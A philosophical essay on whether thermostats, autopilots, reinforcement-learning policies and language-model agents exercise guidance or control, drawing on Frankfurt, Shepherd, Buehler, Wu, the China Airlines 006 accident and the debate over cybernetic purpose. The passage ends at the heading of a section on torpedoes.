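# Whether reinforcement-learning policies and language-model agents exercise guidance or control

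## What the theories of guidance and control require

The philosophy of action studies the difference between what an agent does and what merely happens to it. For example, winking is something a person does, but an eyelid twitch is not, even if the lid moves in the same way. Philosophers have proposed several tests for telling the two apart, and they developed nearly all of them with people and animals in mind.

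Some artificial systems now raise the same question of whether they steer their own behaviour or are only the place where a complicated process goes on. In reinforcement learning, a neural network tries actions, receives a numerical score and is adjusted to score better. Networks trained this way can fly drones or play video games. Language models, which produce text, can run other programs, read an error message and try a different command. Whether such a system steers its own behaviour depends partly on how it works and partly on which theory of action one accepts. The answer may also affect which goals people can justifiably ascribe to the system, though that needs a separate argument.

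### Frankfurt on guidance

Harry Frankfurt's *The Problem of Action* (1978) gave the question its standard form by asking what separates the movements a person makes from movements that just occur in his body. The difference does not seem to lie in the movement itself. The lecture notes *Mind and Reality Lecture 11* illustrate this with silent film. An actor may fall on purpose or by accident, and a man who swings on a rope may move no more gracefully than a man who is merely swung by it.

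When Frankfurt wrote, the leading theory of action was Donald Davidson's causal theory. On that theory, a movement is an action if the right mental states cause it in the right way. For example, a woman flips a switch because she wants light in the room and believes that flipping the switch will provide it, and this want and belief cause her finger to move. Frankfurt objected that the theory makes the whole difference between actions and mere movements depend on what happened beforehand. Carter (2023), in *The Coast is Not Clear*, spells out a consequence that Frankfurt disliked: when someone was halfway through an action, her only basis for knowing that she was acting could be her understanding of how the movement began, not awareness of what was happening at the time.

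The phrase "in the right way" raises a second difficulty. Suppose a climber intends to let go of the rope that holds his partner, and the intention so unnerves him that his grip loosens and the rope slips. The right mental state has caused the right result, but the climber has not performed the action of letting go. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, takes such cases to show that the causal theory leaves out control.

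Frankfurt proposes that an action is behaviour whose course is under the guidance of an agent. As the philosopher Denis Buehler stresses in *Explicating agency*, we must then explain both what guided behaviour is and when the guidance belongs to the agent rather than to some local process inside it.

Frankfurt's answer to the first task is compensatory adjustment. Behaviour is purposive when it would change to offset forces that threaten to push it off course. The correction must come from a mechanism that stands ready to make it and is independent of whatever explains the disturbance. A boat is not being steered if one gust blows it off its line and the next happens to blow it back, because the weather explains both movements.

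The pupil of the eye shows why this is not enough for action. It widens when the light fades and narrows when the light returns. A mechanism in the person produces this adjustment, which serves a purpose, but the guidance is not hers, as it is when she opens her hand. Guidance in a loose sense is very common. *Lecture 11* points out that the structure of a web guides the spider that walks on it, and that roads guide drivers, so the condition about ownership must exclude many cases.

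In Frankfurt's second case, as Steward (2022) describes it in *Animal Agency*, a spider walks across the ground, and then its legs move in exactly the same way because a child has tied strings to them. The spider moves its legs at first, but then the child moves them. Frankfurt held that the same contrast separates raising one's arm from having somebody else lift it. If so, no account of the contrast can rely on capacities that spiders lack. Intention seems to be such a capacity, so it cannot be what makes human movements actions.

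One could object that the contrast is not the same in spiders and in people, which the lecture notes describe as the more promising objection. One could also doubt that spiders lack intentions. The lecturer once told students that no amount of research would turn up intentions in spiders, but later marked the remark as a mistake, and *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* asks how sure anyone can be that spiders lack them. Either way, Steward seems right that people can tell the walking spider is active without first settling whether it has beliefs or intentions. The same may not hold for machines.

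The third case is a driver whose car coasts downhill, moved by gravity alone. He is content with its speed and direction and never touches the controls. Frankfurt still counts the car's movement as under the driver's guidance, because he was prepared to intervene and was in a position to do so more or less effectively. Guidance therefore depends on what would happen if things went wrong. Di Nucci sees an advantage in requiring only this readiness, because an account of action in terms of control would be circular if control were itself something the agent does.

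Alfred Mele, a defender of the causal theory, has two replies, which Carter reports in a paper for Mele's own course. Suppose a mind-reading demon would have paralysed the driver the moment he decided to brake. The driver never decides to brake, so the demon never acts. The coasting still looks like the driver's action, though he was in no position to intervene. Or suppose a reckless driver has resolved to coast no matter what. He does not seem prepared to intervene, yet he still seems to be acting. Carter answers the reckless driver case by weakening the notion of preparedness, since the driver can still brake and guidance needs only that ability. Carter rejects cases like the demon one outright, which is hard to accept.

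An experimenter can test for thin preparedness, the ability to correct, by disturbing a system and observing how it responds. Testing for thick preparedness, a standing intention to correct, would require examining the system's internal workings. A smooth, undisturbed run is weak evidence for either, since a coasting car with a sleeping driver would look the same for a while as one whose driver was ready to intervene.

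Compensation may not even be necessary. Kelley's *A Control Theory of Action* contrasts a leopard, which adjusts throughout the kill, with a frog, whose tongue goes where the frog has aimed it, and counts both as acting. On her theory, action is movement that the mover controls, and control requires an aim, a condition on what would happen in other possible circumstances, and an explanatory link between the aim and the movement. Feedback is only one way to meet those conditions.

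### Shepherd on control

Shepherd (2021), in *The Shape of Agency*, also puts control at the centre and treats it as a matter of degree. Engineers and biologists speak of control wherever they can model a system by goal-states and processes that drive the system towards satisfying them. Shepherd regards this usage as similar to his own, and he allows that a system can have control without being an agent. He asks what it takes for the agent herself, rather than her circulation or early visual system, to exercise control.

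The answer begins with plan-states. Intentions are the clearest example, but Shepherd leaves room for desires, urges and perhaps some perceptual states. He sets three requirements:

- The state represents something as to be done.
- It helps to bring that thing about, and does so at least partly because its content sets out a way to proceed. A state that nudged the agent in the right direction by accident would not qualify.
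- It is a state of the agent, as opposed to a state of some sub-system.

Shepherd admits that the requirement about the agent is "shifty", and he relies on an intuitive grasp of it. He says that the processing in early visual cortex is plausibly controlled, but that the person does not exercise that control.

Shepherd borrows a model from the philosopher Myles Brand, in which a plan is an ordered triple ⟨A, h, g⟩. A is a set of types of behaviour, h orders them by how they depend on one another, and g specifies which results are the goals. The model includes g because two people can share A and h and still have different plans. For example, two cooks may follow the same recipe step by step, one to make a cake and the other to find out whether the recipe works. This requirement is modest, since a single step can be a whole plan, but a goal with no behaviour attached to it is not a plan.

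Matching a plan once is not enough for control. Shepherd gives the example of Frankie, a hopeless batter who hits the practice tee more often than the ball. Frankie shuts his eyes, intends to swing hard and hit a home run, and does. His intention helped cause exactly what he intended, yet nobody would say he controlled the ball's flight over the fence. He lacks control because small changes would almost always prevent the home run, such as a pitch one mile an hour faster or an inch lower, or slightly more tired muscles.

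Shepherd calls the missing property flexible repeatability and defines a measure of it. The measure involves an agent J, a plan-state P, a level of match L between behaviour and plan, and a set of circumstances C. J has control to degree DR if and only if C is well selected, J reaches level L in a proportion DR of the circumstances in C, and P plays a causal role in J's behaviour in every circumstance in C.

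His worked example is a darts player, Bill, who aims at the bullseye in 100 circumstances. Bill hits it 11 times, so his control at the level of a perfect match is 0.11. He lands within one inch 46 times and within five inches 82 times, so his control at those looser levels is 0.46 and 0.82. Each figure measures his control at a different level of precision, and none is the single true measure.

When players have different plans, one can hold only the goal fixed and count how often each player achieves it. A professional and an amateur darts player may both aim for the triple-twenty but differ in stance, grip and where they direct their attention. The amateur may do well in his own pub with his own darts and badly anywhere else.

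Much depends on what counts as a "well selected" set of circumstances. Shepherd asks that the set be large enough that further cases would not change the result much, and that the investigator state which conditions stay fixed, which vary and how far. Beyond that, the choice depends partly on what the investigator wants to know. An agent might score 0.8 over one set, 0.7 over another and 0.26 over a third, and Shepherd declines to average these scores into a basic level of control. He compares the possession of control to a histogram with many dimensions. This is sensible, but a success rate then tells one very little without a description of the circumstances behind it, and a favourable choice of circumstances can make almost any system look better than it is.

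Reaching the goal also does not determine how much control an agent exercised on a given occasion. In an earlier article, *The Contours of Control*, Shepherd considers a basketball player who means to sink the ball without touching the rim. One shot hits the back of the rim and drops in off an odd bounce. Another comes closer to the intended path but rolls out. Shepherd denies that the lucky shot involved more control. He therefore starts with what the agent can do repeatedly and uses that to explain a single exercise of control. Roughly, an agent who has control exercises it when she behaves in her normal way in carrying out the plan.

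### Whose guidance, and which option

Buehler, in *Agential capacities*, examines the requirement that Shepherd leaves to intuition. Many causal theorists now say that an intention steers behaviour through a feedback mechanism, which compares what the body is doing with what the agent intends. This may explain how behaviour is corrected, but thermostats and the endocrine system also contain feedback mechanisms, and Buehler complains that no causal theorist has said which property makes such a mechanism's work the agent's own. His candidate, for human beings, is the executive system, which psychologists posit to explain how people keep to a task. It brings in the abilities the task needs, holds relevant information in working memory, gives extra resources to some processes and suppresses others. When a birder searches the trees for a robin, for example, her executive system keeps an image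 of the robin active, increases that image's influence on where she looks next, and reduces the pull of a bright yellow flower. If a loud bang behind her seizes her attention anyway, she has not guided it there.

The executive system is itself only a part of her, so one may wonder what appealing to it explains. Buehler replies that it draws on her beliefs, intentions and desires, and coordinates activity across more or less all her other sub-systems in the light of her goal. He also cites experiments in which a load on working memory slows people's visual search and makes them more distractible. This evidence concerns one kind of human action, and Buehler explicitly does not claim that every possible agent needs an executive system. Lacking one would therefore not disqualify a machine, but it would leave open what else in the machine did the integrating.

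Wayne Wu explains action in terms of selection. In *Attention as Selection for Action*, he imagines a person who sees a football and a basketball and can kick with either leg. Four kicks are available, but she can perform only one at a time, and she does nothing unless something links one of the balls to one of her legs. Wu calls this the Many-Many Problem, and he thinks it would remain even for someone who could prepare all four kicks at once. Selection alone is not enough for action, since a machine that sorts gum balls by size also selects. The subject must do the selecting, and in intentional action her intention must shape the selection. Wu later widened the account in *Prècis of Movements of the Mind*, where he uses "bias" for any internal factor that favours one option and explains why it was selected, so an intention is one bias among others. He also treats control as applying to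 particular features of an action. When someone reaches for a glass, he writes in *Movements of the Mind. Post 1*, her intention covers which glass she reaches for, while the exact rotation of her wrist is automatic.

*Problems for Selection Problems* (2024) objects that some intentional actions are causally necessitated and so cannot be choices among several causally possible alternatives. For readers who doubt that all intentional actions arise from solving a selection problem, Wu offers the weaker claim that the actions that interest theorists do. If the alternatives must be causally possible at the moment of choice, a deterministic program never selects in the required sense. But it may select if its repertoire only has to contain other pairings of input and response that slightly different conditions would have brought out.

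### Five questions for any system

Put together, these theories yield five questions that one can ask of a spider, a thermostat or a piece of software.

1. Does it compensate?
2. Does it represent what is to be done?
3. Does it succeed across varied circumstances?
4. Does it select among options?
5. Is the controlling process the whole system's or a part's?

Compensation is the easiest to test. One disturbs the system, sees whether it recovers, and checks that the recovery was not just another effect of the disturbance. Recovery is weak evidence, since even the pupil can pass this test. Failure to recover counts against guidance in Frankfurt's sense, but if Kelley is right about the frog, the system may still be acting.

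Representation is harder to establish, because two systems might behave alike while only one of them contains a state that represents what is to be done. Better evidence would come from altering a candidate state while keeping the environment fixed, and checking whether the behaviour changes to fit the state's new content. Shepherd holds that an agent needs a plan-state to exercise control, but Di Nucci argues that control does not require psychological states as causes. A system without plan-states could fail on Shepherd's account and still be a candidate for guidance on Frankfurt's.

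Success across circumstances can be measured only once a plan has been specified, because the measure counts successes at carrying out that plan. The measure therefore depends on a judgment about the plan, even though it looks like the most objective of the five because it yields a number. In Bill's case, the story stipulates that he wants the bullseye. With a machine, the investigator may be tempted to use the designer's goal. A high success rate then shows that the machine reliably does what the designer wanted, but whether it does so by following a plan of its own is still the question about representation.

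To test whether a system selects, researchers need to identify which other pairings of input and response were open to it and what inside it favoured the one that occurred. In Wu's theory, the inputs are a subject's mental states, such as seeing or remembering a ball. Researchers who keep this requirement have to decide whether a machine has mental states before asking whether it selects. They can also test for the structure alone, but finding it would not establish action in Wu's full sense.

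The question about wholes and parts is the most difficult. An animal's body shows at least roughly where the whole begins and ends, but software has no comparable boundary. Buehler's two marks are some help. The first is whether the controlling process draws on the system's other states that bear on its goals, and the second is whether it coordinates most of the system's parts or only one. Neither mark is a definition, and using either requires first saying what the system is.

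Some philosophers would not be persuaded by five positive answers. Steward discusses the paramecium, a single-celled creature whose direction of movement depends on a few factors such as the temperature and acidity of the water. If such factors completely fix its movements, then on one view nothing is left for the paramecium to settle, and it belongs with robots and self-driving cars among the things that do not act. Adding randomness would not change this, because on the same view an agent does not settle what happens by chance. Steward contrasts this with a view she draws from Daniel Dennett, on which an agent is anything that is useful to treat as one when predicting what it will do, and the boundary is a matter of degree. No experiment on a machine will decide between these two views, and the five questions are for people who think that the details of a mechanism can matter.

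### Controllers, policies and language-model agents

A feedback controller measures some quantity, compares the measurement with a set-point, and acts to reduce the difference. A thermostat does this for a room's temperature, and an autopilot can do it for an aircraft's heading. Such devices are the natural place to begin, especially for anyone who accepts cybernetic teleology, the view that purposive behaviour just is behaviour corrected by feedback about its distance from a goal. They clearly compensate for deviations from the set-point, but it is less clear whether the set-point represents anything as something to be done, and whether a device that is little more than one control loop has a whole to which the guidance could belong.

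Reinforcement learning produces a policy, a function that maps observations, such as camera images, to outputs, such as motor commands. During training, the policy's outputs earn a numerical reward based on their results, and an optimizer uses the reward to adjust the network's weights, which determine what it computes. Engineers often then switch the optimizer off and run a frozen policy, whose weights no longer change. A frozen policy can still correct its course because its output can change with each new observation. It need not contain anything like a set-point. It usually does not receive the reward as an input either, so it may not represent what the reward measured. One must also decide whether to examine the policy alone or together with its optimizer. This choice matters a great deal for the philosopher Patrick Butlin's account of agency, which is based on learning.

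A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop: it calls a tool such as a search engine or a code interpreter, reads the result and chooses the next step. The scaffold is an ordinary program around the model that runs the tool calls, keeps the memory and determines when to stop. These systems often write out a plan in words, which seems to represent what is to be done. Shepherd also requires the plan's content to help produce the behaviour, and a model might write one plan but act on some other basis. One test is to edit the plan partway through and see whether the later steps follow the edit. Ownership is harder to settle here than in a thermostat, because control is divided among the model's weights, the scaffold's code and the user who wrote the instructions.

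## The thermostat and the aircraft autopilot

Philosophers often use the thermostat as a counterexample to theories of guidance. It corrects for cold weather, much as Frankfurt's account of purposive behaviour requires, yet hardly anyone thinks it acts. An autopilot makes the same kind of correction with more feedback loops, and investigators of one accident could follow its corrections almost second by second.

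### A room heater

Imagine a heater that supplies 300 watts for every degree by which a room falls below a set-point of 20°C. The room loses 100 watts for every degree by which it is warmer than the air outdoors. If T is the temperature of the room and D the temperature outdoors, then:

heating = 300 × (20 − T)

loss = 100 × (T − D)

The room warms while heating exceeds heat loss and cools while heat loss exceeds heating, so its temperature settles where the two are equal, at T = 15 + D/4. When it is 0 degrees outside, the room settles at 15 degrees and the heater supplies 1,500 watts. When it is 10 degrees outside, the room settles at 17.5 degrees and the heater supplies 750 watts.

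If this heater instead supplied a constant 1,500 watts, the room would always settle 15 degrees above the outdoor temperature, so the same change in the weather would take it from 15 to 25 degrees. Feedback reduces this ten-degree swing to two and a half degrees. It can do this because the heater's output affects its next measurement. John Dewey made a similar point about animals in a passage that Cziko quotes in *Adapted Behavior as the Control of Perception*. Dewey argued that behaviour is a circuit and not an arc, because a stimulus determines a movement, which then helps to determine the next stimulus.

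The feedback heater still leaves the room at 15 degrees on a freezing day, five short of its set-point. It has to fall short, because at 20 degrees the error would be zero and so would the heating. A stronger response of 900 watts per degree of error would bring the room to 18. But if the thermometer lags behind the room, a very strong response makes the temperature overshoot and swing back and forth.

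Engineers usually remove the remaining error with integral action, which adds up the error over time and supplies extra heat in proportion to the total. Suppose the controller adds 50 watts for each degree-hour, which is one degree of error lasting one hour. While the room is below 20 degrees, the total grows, and so does the heating. The total stops changing only when the error is zero. On the freezing day, this happens once 40 degree-hours have accumulated, which supply the 2,000 watts that a room at 20 degrees loses.

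This works only if the heater can supply 2,000 watts. If its maximum is 1,500, the room stays at 15 degrees with the heater fully on, however large the accumulated error becomes.

### How an autopilot holds a course

An autopilot nests loops of this kind inside one another. Suppose an aircraft points ten degrees left of its selected heading. An outer loop converts that error into a desired bank to the right. An inner loop compares the desired bank with the actual one and moves the ailerons, the hinged surfaces on the wings that roll the aircraft. As the heading error shrinks, the outer loop reduces the desired bank, so the aircraft levels out as it reaches the selected heading. To hold altitude, an outer loop converts an error in height into a desired pitch, and an inner loop moves the elevators on the tail. The inner loops get their set-points from the outer loops, which get theirs from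 the pilots or a navigation computer.

A mode determines which quantities the autopilot holds and where the set-points come from. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) describes the modes of one airliner. In cruise, a computer called the Performance Management System could hold a selected altitude through the autopilot and a selected speed through the throttles, while an inertial navigation system supplied the track. If a pilot switched the Performance Management System off, the autopilot held the aircraft's pitch instead of its altitude but kept following the track. The pilot could then raise or lower the nose by turning a small wheel between the seats.

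Pilots can disconnect an autopilot whenever they choose, and many autopilots also disconnect themselves when they detect certain faults. An engine failure does not always disconnect the autopilot. Boeing's training manual for the 747 told pilots that if an engine failed while the autopilot was on, they should add thrust, adjust the rudder until the control wheel was roughly centred, and then disengage the autopilot. Pilots had to adjust the rudder themselves because this autopilot did not use it. The autopilot controlled roll with only the ailerons and the spoilers, which are panels on top of the wings, and it could turn the control wheel only about 22 degrees.

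### China Airlines flight 006

On 19 February 1985, China Airlines flight 006 was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific from Taipei to Los Angeles, with 274 people aboard. It met light turbulence, and the Performance Management System reduced thrust and then increased it again. Three engines responded, but the outer engine on the right wing stayed near idle and lost power completely at about 10:12:42. The left engines were now producing more thrust than the right, which tended to turn and roll the aircraft to the right.

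The autopilot countered by turning the control wheel to the left. The wheel stood at about 7 degrees just before the engine lost power and at about 20 degrees some thirty seconds later. Throughout, the left wing stayed about three degrees low, so the aircraft looked almost level. But the aircraft was slowing down, and the autopilot needed more and more aileron as it did. Using aileron without rudder to counter the uneven thrust also made the aircraft slip sideways, which added drag and slowed it further.

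At 10:13:43 the wheel reached 22.9 degrees, the most the autopilot could apply. The aircraft slowly began to roll to the right. Fifteen seconds later its wings were level, and by 10:14:33 it had banked 23 degrees to the right with the wheel still turned hard to the left.

The captain was watching the airspeed. At about 10:14:30 he switched off the Performance Management System to lower the nose. When the speed kept falling, he disconnected the autopilot at 10:14:50 to lower the nose faster by hand. By then the aircraft had banked 64 degrees. The wheel returned to centre within a few seconds, and the aircraft rolled onto its back and dropped more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. The captain regained stable flight only at about 9,500 feet. Two people were seriously injured.

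The NTSB blamed the captain's preoccupation with the engine trouble and his failure to monitor his instruments. It also found that he had relied too much on the autopilot, which had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. The autopilot had been correcting for the engine trouble all along, but for the last minute or so its corrections were no longer enough. It was still applying nearly all the aileron it could when the captain switched it off.

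### What the two devices do

Both devices compensate, but a system can also recover without compensating. Suppose a draught chills the room with the constant heater to 10 degrees and somebody then shuts the window. The room returns to 15 because a cooler room loses less heat, while the heater's output stays the same. With the feedback heater, one can watch the output rise. On flight 006, the evidence of compensation was the control wheel, because one couldn't tell from the nearly level wings how much correction was keeping them level.

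It is harder to say whether a set-point is a plan-state. Turning the dial from 20 to 18 changes the heating to match, so the set-point passes the test of altering a state while leaving its surroundings alone. But Shepherd also requires a plan-state's content to set out a way to proceed. "20 degrees" gives only a result, and the way to achieve it, 300 watts for each degree of error, is in the circuit. One could reply that the set-point and circuit together represent a one-step plan to heat the room. But if the wiring that carries out a step also counts as representing it, then presumably so do the muscles of the pupil. One also cannot infer the set-point from the behaviour, since a heater that gave a constant 1,500 watts plus 300 for each degree below 15 would behave identically.

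The autopilot comes closer to having a plan. The Performance Management System could store up to 36 waypoints, and an ordered list of places to fly to is at least a series of steps. The desired bank is also a sub-goal, which the outer loop sets in order to reach the heading. However, Shepherd also requires that the state belong to the agent and not to a sub-system. Applying this requirement to an autopilot means first deciding whether the autopilot is an agent, so the requirement cannot help answer that question.

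If success means that the room settles within three degrees of 20, and the circumstances are outdoor temperatures spread evenly from 0 to 20, the simple feedback heater succeeds in 60 per cent of circumstances and the constant heater in 30 per cent. A feedback heater with integral action and enough power succeeds in all of them. But if the outdoor temperature varies only between 2 and 8 degrees, the constant heater always succeeds, while the simple feedback heater succeeds only at the very top of the range. Shepherd's definition avoids the absurd conclusion that the constant heater has more control, because it requires a plan-state to help cause the behaviour in every circumstance, and the constant heater does not even have a set-point.

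The autopilot's score also depends on the circumstances. It kept the wings roughly level for a minute and a half, turning the control wheel no more than 10 degrees, while the faulty engine was near idle and the speed was steady at about 250 knots. It failed to keep them level when that engine was dead and the speed was falling.

A thermostat does not seem to select anything. It takes one measurement and turns one heater on or off, and at a given setting each temperature leads to only one of the two, much as in a reflex. Wu derives his claim that every action solves a selection problem from the contrast between actions and reflexes. But if some intentional actions solve no selection problem either, as *Problems for Selection Problems* argues, the lack of selection would not prove that the thermostat does not act.

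The autopilot has several sources of guidance and several surfaces to move, and the crew usually pairs them by choosing a mode. As a small exception, the Performance Management System switched from climb to cruise by itself at the top of the climb if the pilots had armed it to do so. In that case, a condition inside the device determined the next mode. This partly resembles the structure Wu describes, but without the mental inputs.

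For most of flight 006, the captain resembled Frankfurt's coasting driver, so Frankfurt would presumably say that the flight was under his guidance even though the autopilot made the corrections. But this holds only while the captain could intervene effectively, and he gradually lost that ability. The instrument that showed the bank was right beside his airspeed indicator, yet he did not notice the bank until he had disconnected the autopilot. When he did take over, his control movements probably made things worse. He could move the controls throughout, so the ability to intervene effectively must include knowing, or being able to find out in time, what needs correcting.

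The designers had decided that the autopilot would not use the rudder and could turn the control wheel no more than 22 degrees. Those decisions explain why it corrected as it did, but the designers could not correct anything that morning. They guided the aircraft only in the loose sense that road builders guide drivers.

A thermostat has only one loop, so it makes little difference whether we attribute guidance to the loop or to the whole device. The autopilot and the Performance Management System had several loops, and flight 006 shows how little connected them. One loop held the altitude and another countered the roll, while the throttles kept the three good engines close to their cruising limit. With one engine out, an aircraft of that weight should have been cruising at about 37,000 feet. The automation could fly a descent, which would have helped preserve the speed the ailerons needed.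 But each loop reduced its own error as far as it could, and nothing in the automation gave up altitude to protect the aircraft. The automation held altitude while the speed fell, until the captain intervened.

### Replies to the thermostat objection

The objection applies to all three families of theory. A thermostat seems to guide a room's temperature if readiness to correct is enough for guidance, and to control it if reliable success is enough for control. An engineer could easily make it select as well, by adding a second sensor, a second heater and a switch that pairs sensors with heaters. Yet a thermostat does not seem to do anything in the sense that a person lighting a fire does.

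One reply is to accept thermostats as minimal agents. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett writes that Dennett would treat a thermostat as closing its switch because it perceives that the room is too cold, wants the room warmer and thinks that closing the switch will warm it. People who accept this can still distinguish grades of agency. *Agency as Internal Control* (Babcock and McShea, 2024) ties agency to hierarchical structure, control and goal-directedness. By that standard, an autopilot with nested control loops might rank above a thermostat with only one.

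Shepherd's discussion of very simple systems suggests another way to judge how close they come to agency. He imagines a thing that can only drift in one direction along a surface and "wins" if it happens to fall into a gap. It meets a standard of success without coming closer to being an agent. A paramecium does come closer, because it steers towards or away from a stimulus depending on what its sensors register. A thermostat also responds differently to different conditions, but it serves the needs of the people in the room, whereas the paramecium's movements serve its own needs.

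A serious objection to counting thermostats as agents is that the pupil of the eye and the endocrine system would also count, so a person would contain many minimal agents. We would then need to explain how the person's agency differs from theirs, which is the problem Frankfurt began with.

Bennett thinks that describing a thermostat in terms of wants and beliefs is instructive but false. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, he argues that a single mechanical generalisation also covers everything a thermostat does to keep a room near 68°F: its switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70. In his view, talk of goals is legitimate only where it unites behaviour that no one mechanism explains. An animal seeking food may run, dig, swim or keep still in response to many different sights and smells, and one can predict that it will go after a rabbit "somehow" without knowing how. The condition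 is a matter of degree, since a system may use two mechanisms or thousands.

The autopilot has several goals, but it seems to fall well short of this condition for each of them. It kept the wings level by using the ailerons and spoilers together, and when these reached their limit, it did not find another way. Nobody had connected it to the rudder, but that alone does not show that it lacked the goal, since an animal with a broken leg still has its goals. However, an injured animal usually tries something else, and the autopilot did not begin a descent, although the automation could fly one.

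Christopher Peacocke objected that Bennett's condition would rule out a creature with only one way of catching flies. Bennett replied that the creature satisfies the condition if many kinds of sensory clue lead it to make the same movement. If one simple stimulus always produces one simple movement, he accepts that the creature has no thoughts or wants. Bennett's condition therefore excludes thermostats but may also exclude some simple animals, perhaps even Frankfurt's spider. The result also depends on what counts as one mechanism, which may not be obvious in a complicated device.

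Fred Dretske's answer concerns how the device came to be arranged as it is. A drop in temperature triggers the heating, but it has that effect because somebody wired the thermostat that way. For Dretske, a system has purposes of its own only if its internal states came to control its behaviour because of what they indicated, roughly as happens when an animal learns. This excludes the thermostat and the autopilot, whose designers fixed the responses in advance. But it also seems to exclude innate behaviour, including the spider's walk if the spider never had to learn it. It also implies that two devices with identical parts and behaviour could differ in whether they have purposes, because only one of them had learned.

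Buehler's work suggests looking for a central process, a need that some causal theorists had already seen. John Bishop, for example, required the feedback mechanism to connect with an agent's "central" states, but Buehler complains in *Agential capacities* that Bishop never said what made a state central. Buehler's account is more informative, since the executive system coordinates a person's other processes in light of her goal. This explains why her pupils' adjustments are not hers. It also fits the case of flight 006, where nothing in the automation weighed altitude against speed.

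Requiring coordination is less effective at excluding the thermostat itself. Its one loop coordinates everything in it, since there is nothing else to coordinate. To exclude it, one would have to say how many partly independent processes an agent must have, and any such number looks arbitrary. Buehler's account concerns human beings and does not specify a minimum.

Shepherd can accept that the thermostat has control and deny that this makes it an agent. This seems the most sensible verdict on both devices. It lets engineers keep talking about control as they always have, without anyone having to attribute desires to a thermostat. But control then no longer separates agents from everything else, so something else must. Shepherd suggests that agents have standards of success that apply to them, behave coherently in light of those standards, and meet them fairly reliably. However, he declines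 to make these features necessary conditions, and the autopilot has all of them to some degree. Someone who says that the autopilot controls the aircraft but is not an agent may well be right, but still has to explain why it is not an agent.

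## The homing torpedo and the problem of missing goals

A thermostat and an autopilot correct errors, but people decide what counts as an error. In the 1940s and 1950s, scientists and philosophers argued about whether error correction could give a machine a purpose anyway. One of their examples was a torpedo that steers itself towards its target.

### Purpose as negative feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the work led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as behaviour that closes the gap between the present state and an intended one.

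The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth helped them generalise the idea. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) classified behaviour by a thing's inputs and outputs, without looking inside it. It counted any change in a thing relative to its surroundings as behaviour. Behaviour is active if the thing itself supplies the energy, which a thrown stone does not. Active behaviour is purposeful if one can interpret it as directed at a goal, a final condition in which the thing reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event.

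"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls purposeful behaviour teleological if negative feedback controls it, meaning that signals from the goal keep correcting the behaviour while it is under way. An amoeba does this without prediction when it follows a moving source. A cat chasing a mouse also predicts, since it runs towards where the mouse will be.

Rosenblueth and colleagues called a target-seeking torpedo, whose steering depends on the target, intrinsically purposeful. A clock is not, although people make clocks for a purpose, because it doesn't move towards a specific final condition. Nor is a gun, because although someone may use it for a definite purpose, it works just as well when fired at random.

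The distinction is less clear than these examples suggest. The same paper describes a machine that someone has set to run into a lamp, although it cannot detect light, and classifies its behaviour as purposeful without feedback. It is hard to see how this machine differs from an aimed gun. Yet the paper also proposes that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, since signals from the goal must direct it at some time. On that stricter view, which is cybernetic teleology proper, the torpedo still has a purpose but the lamp machine does not.

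Rosenblueth and colleagues wanted to separate teleology, the explanation of behaviour by its ends, from the idea that a later event causes an earlier one. The torpedo turns because of the signals reaching it now, not because of the future explosion.

They also described a machine that overcorrects as it chases a moving light, overshooting by more each time until it misses altogether. They compared it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely as he lifts a glass of water to his mouth. They had no doubt that both the machine and the patient had goals, so their own paper includes behaviour that has a goal but never reaches it.

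### Taylor's objections and the car

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor objected to nearly all of this. He pointed out that if behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, a still object behaves whenever the things around it move. He complained that the paper he was criticising never defined "correlation", which ordinarily covers almost any mutual relationship. He also attacked the notion of a final condition, which does seem too broad. A clock that runs down and stops exactly at midnight has reached a definite correlation with an event. Only the requirement of feedback excludes it, because midnight does not affect how the clock runs.

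Better definitions might meet these complaints. Taylor's more serious objection was that people have purposes concerning things that do not exist. A man may feel around a dark room for matches when there are none. There are no matches to send him signals, and he will never reach a final condition that involves them, yet he is plainly looking for matches. This is the goal-failure objection. If a purpose is a relation to a goal object, behaviour aimed at something absent or never reached seems to have no purpose.

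Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, noting drily that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their earlier paper. They insisted that scientists must be able to recognise a purpose from the act, without examining or speculating about whatever performs it. They imagined a car following a man along a road, clearly trying to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if sensors and mechanical controls, rather than a human driver, were steering the car.

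It makes no difference to the man on the road. An observer can also learn a lot about the car's goal by watching it. If the man stops and the car stops behind him, it was probably only following him. But suppose that a human driver wants to kill Smith and has mistaken Jones for him. The driver's purpose concerns Smith, who may be in another city, and the car's path does not reveal this. In a rejoinder, Taylor made the related point that a person does not need to watch his own behaviour to infer his purpose. He analysed purpose in terms of desires and beliefs, and he thought it difficult to identify a machine's goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

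### Scheffler's cat

Israel Scheffler developed the objections further in *The Anatomy of Inquiry* (1963), arguing against the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, who had defined goal-directed behaviour by its pattern. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) describes theories of this kind as holding that a system has a goal if it reaches the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes, and corrects for disturbances on the way.

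Scheffler noticed that, on Braithwaite's account, one could ascribe a goal only after seeing similar behaviour succeed. A system that always fails would have no goal. Braithwaite could drop the requirement of success, but then he would have to say which goal a failing system has. Scheffler's example is a cat that crouches in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. Its crouching fits the goal of catching a mouse, but it also fits the goal of catching a bird, and the cat would go after a bowl of cream too if one appeared.

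This is the goal-indeterminacy objection. The same feedback behaviour fits several descriptions of its goal, and nothing in the behaviour determines which is correct. The objection is most troublesome when the behaviour fails, because the goal can no longer be identified from where the behaviour ended. Braithwaite and his allies could not answer that the cat intends to catch a mouse, because they hoped to explain goals without using notions such as intention.

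### A torpedo and a decoy

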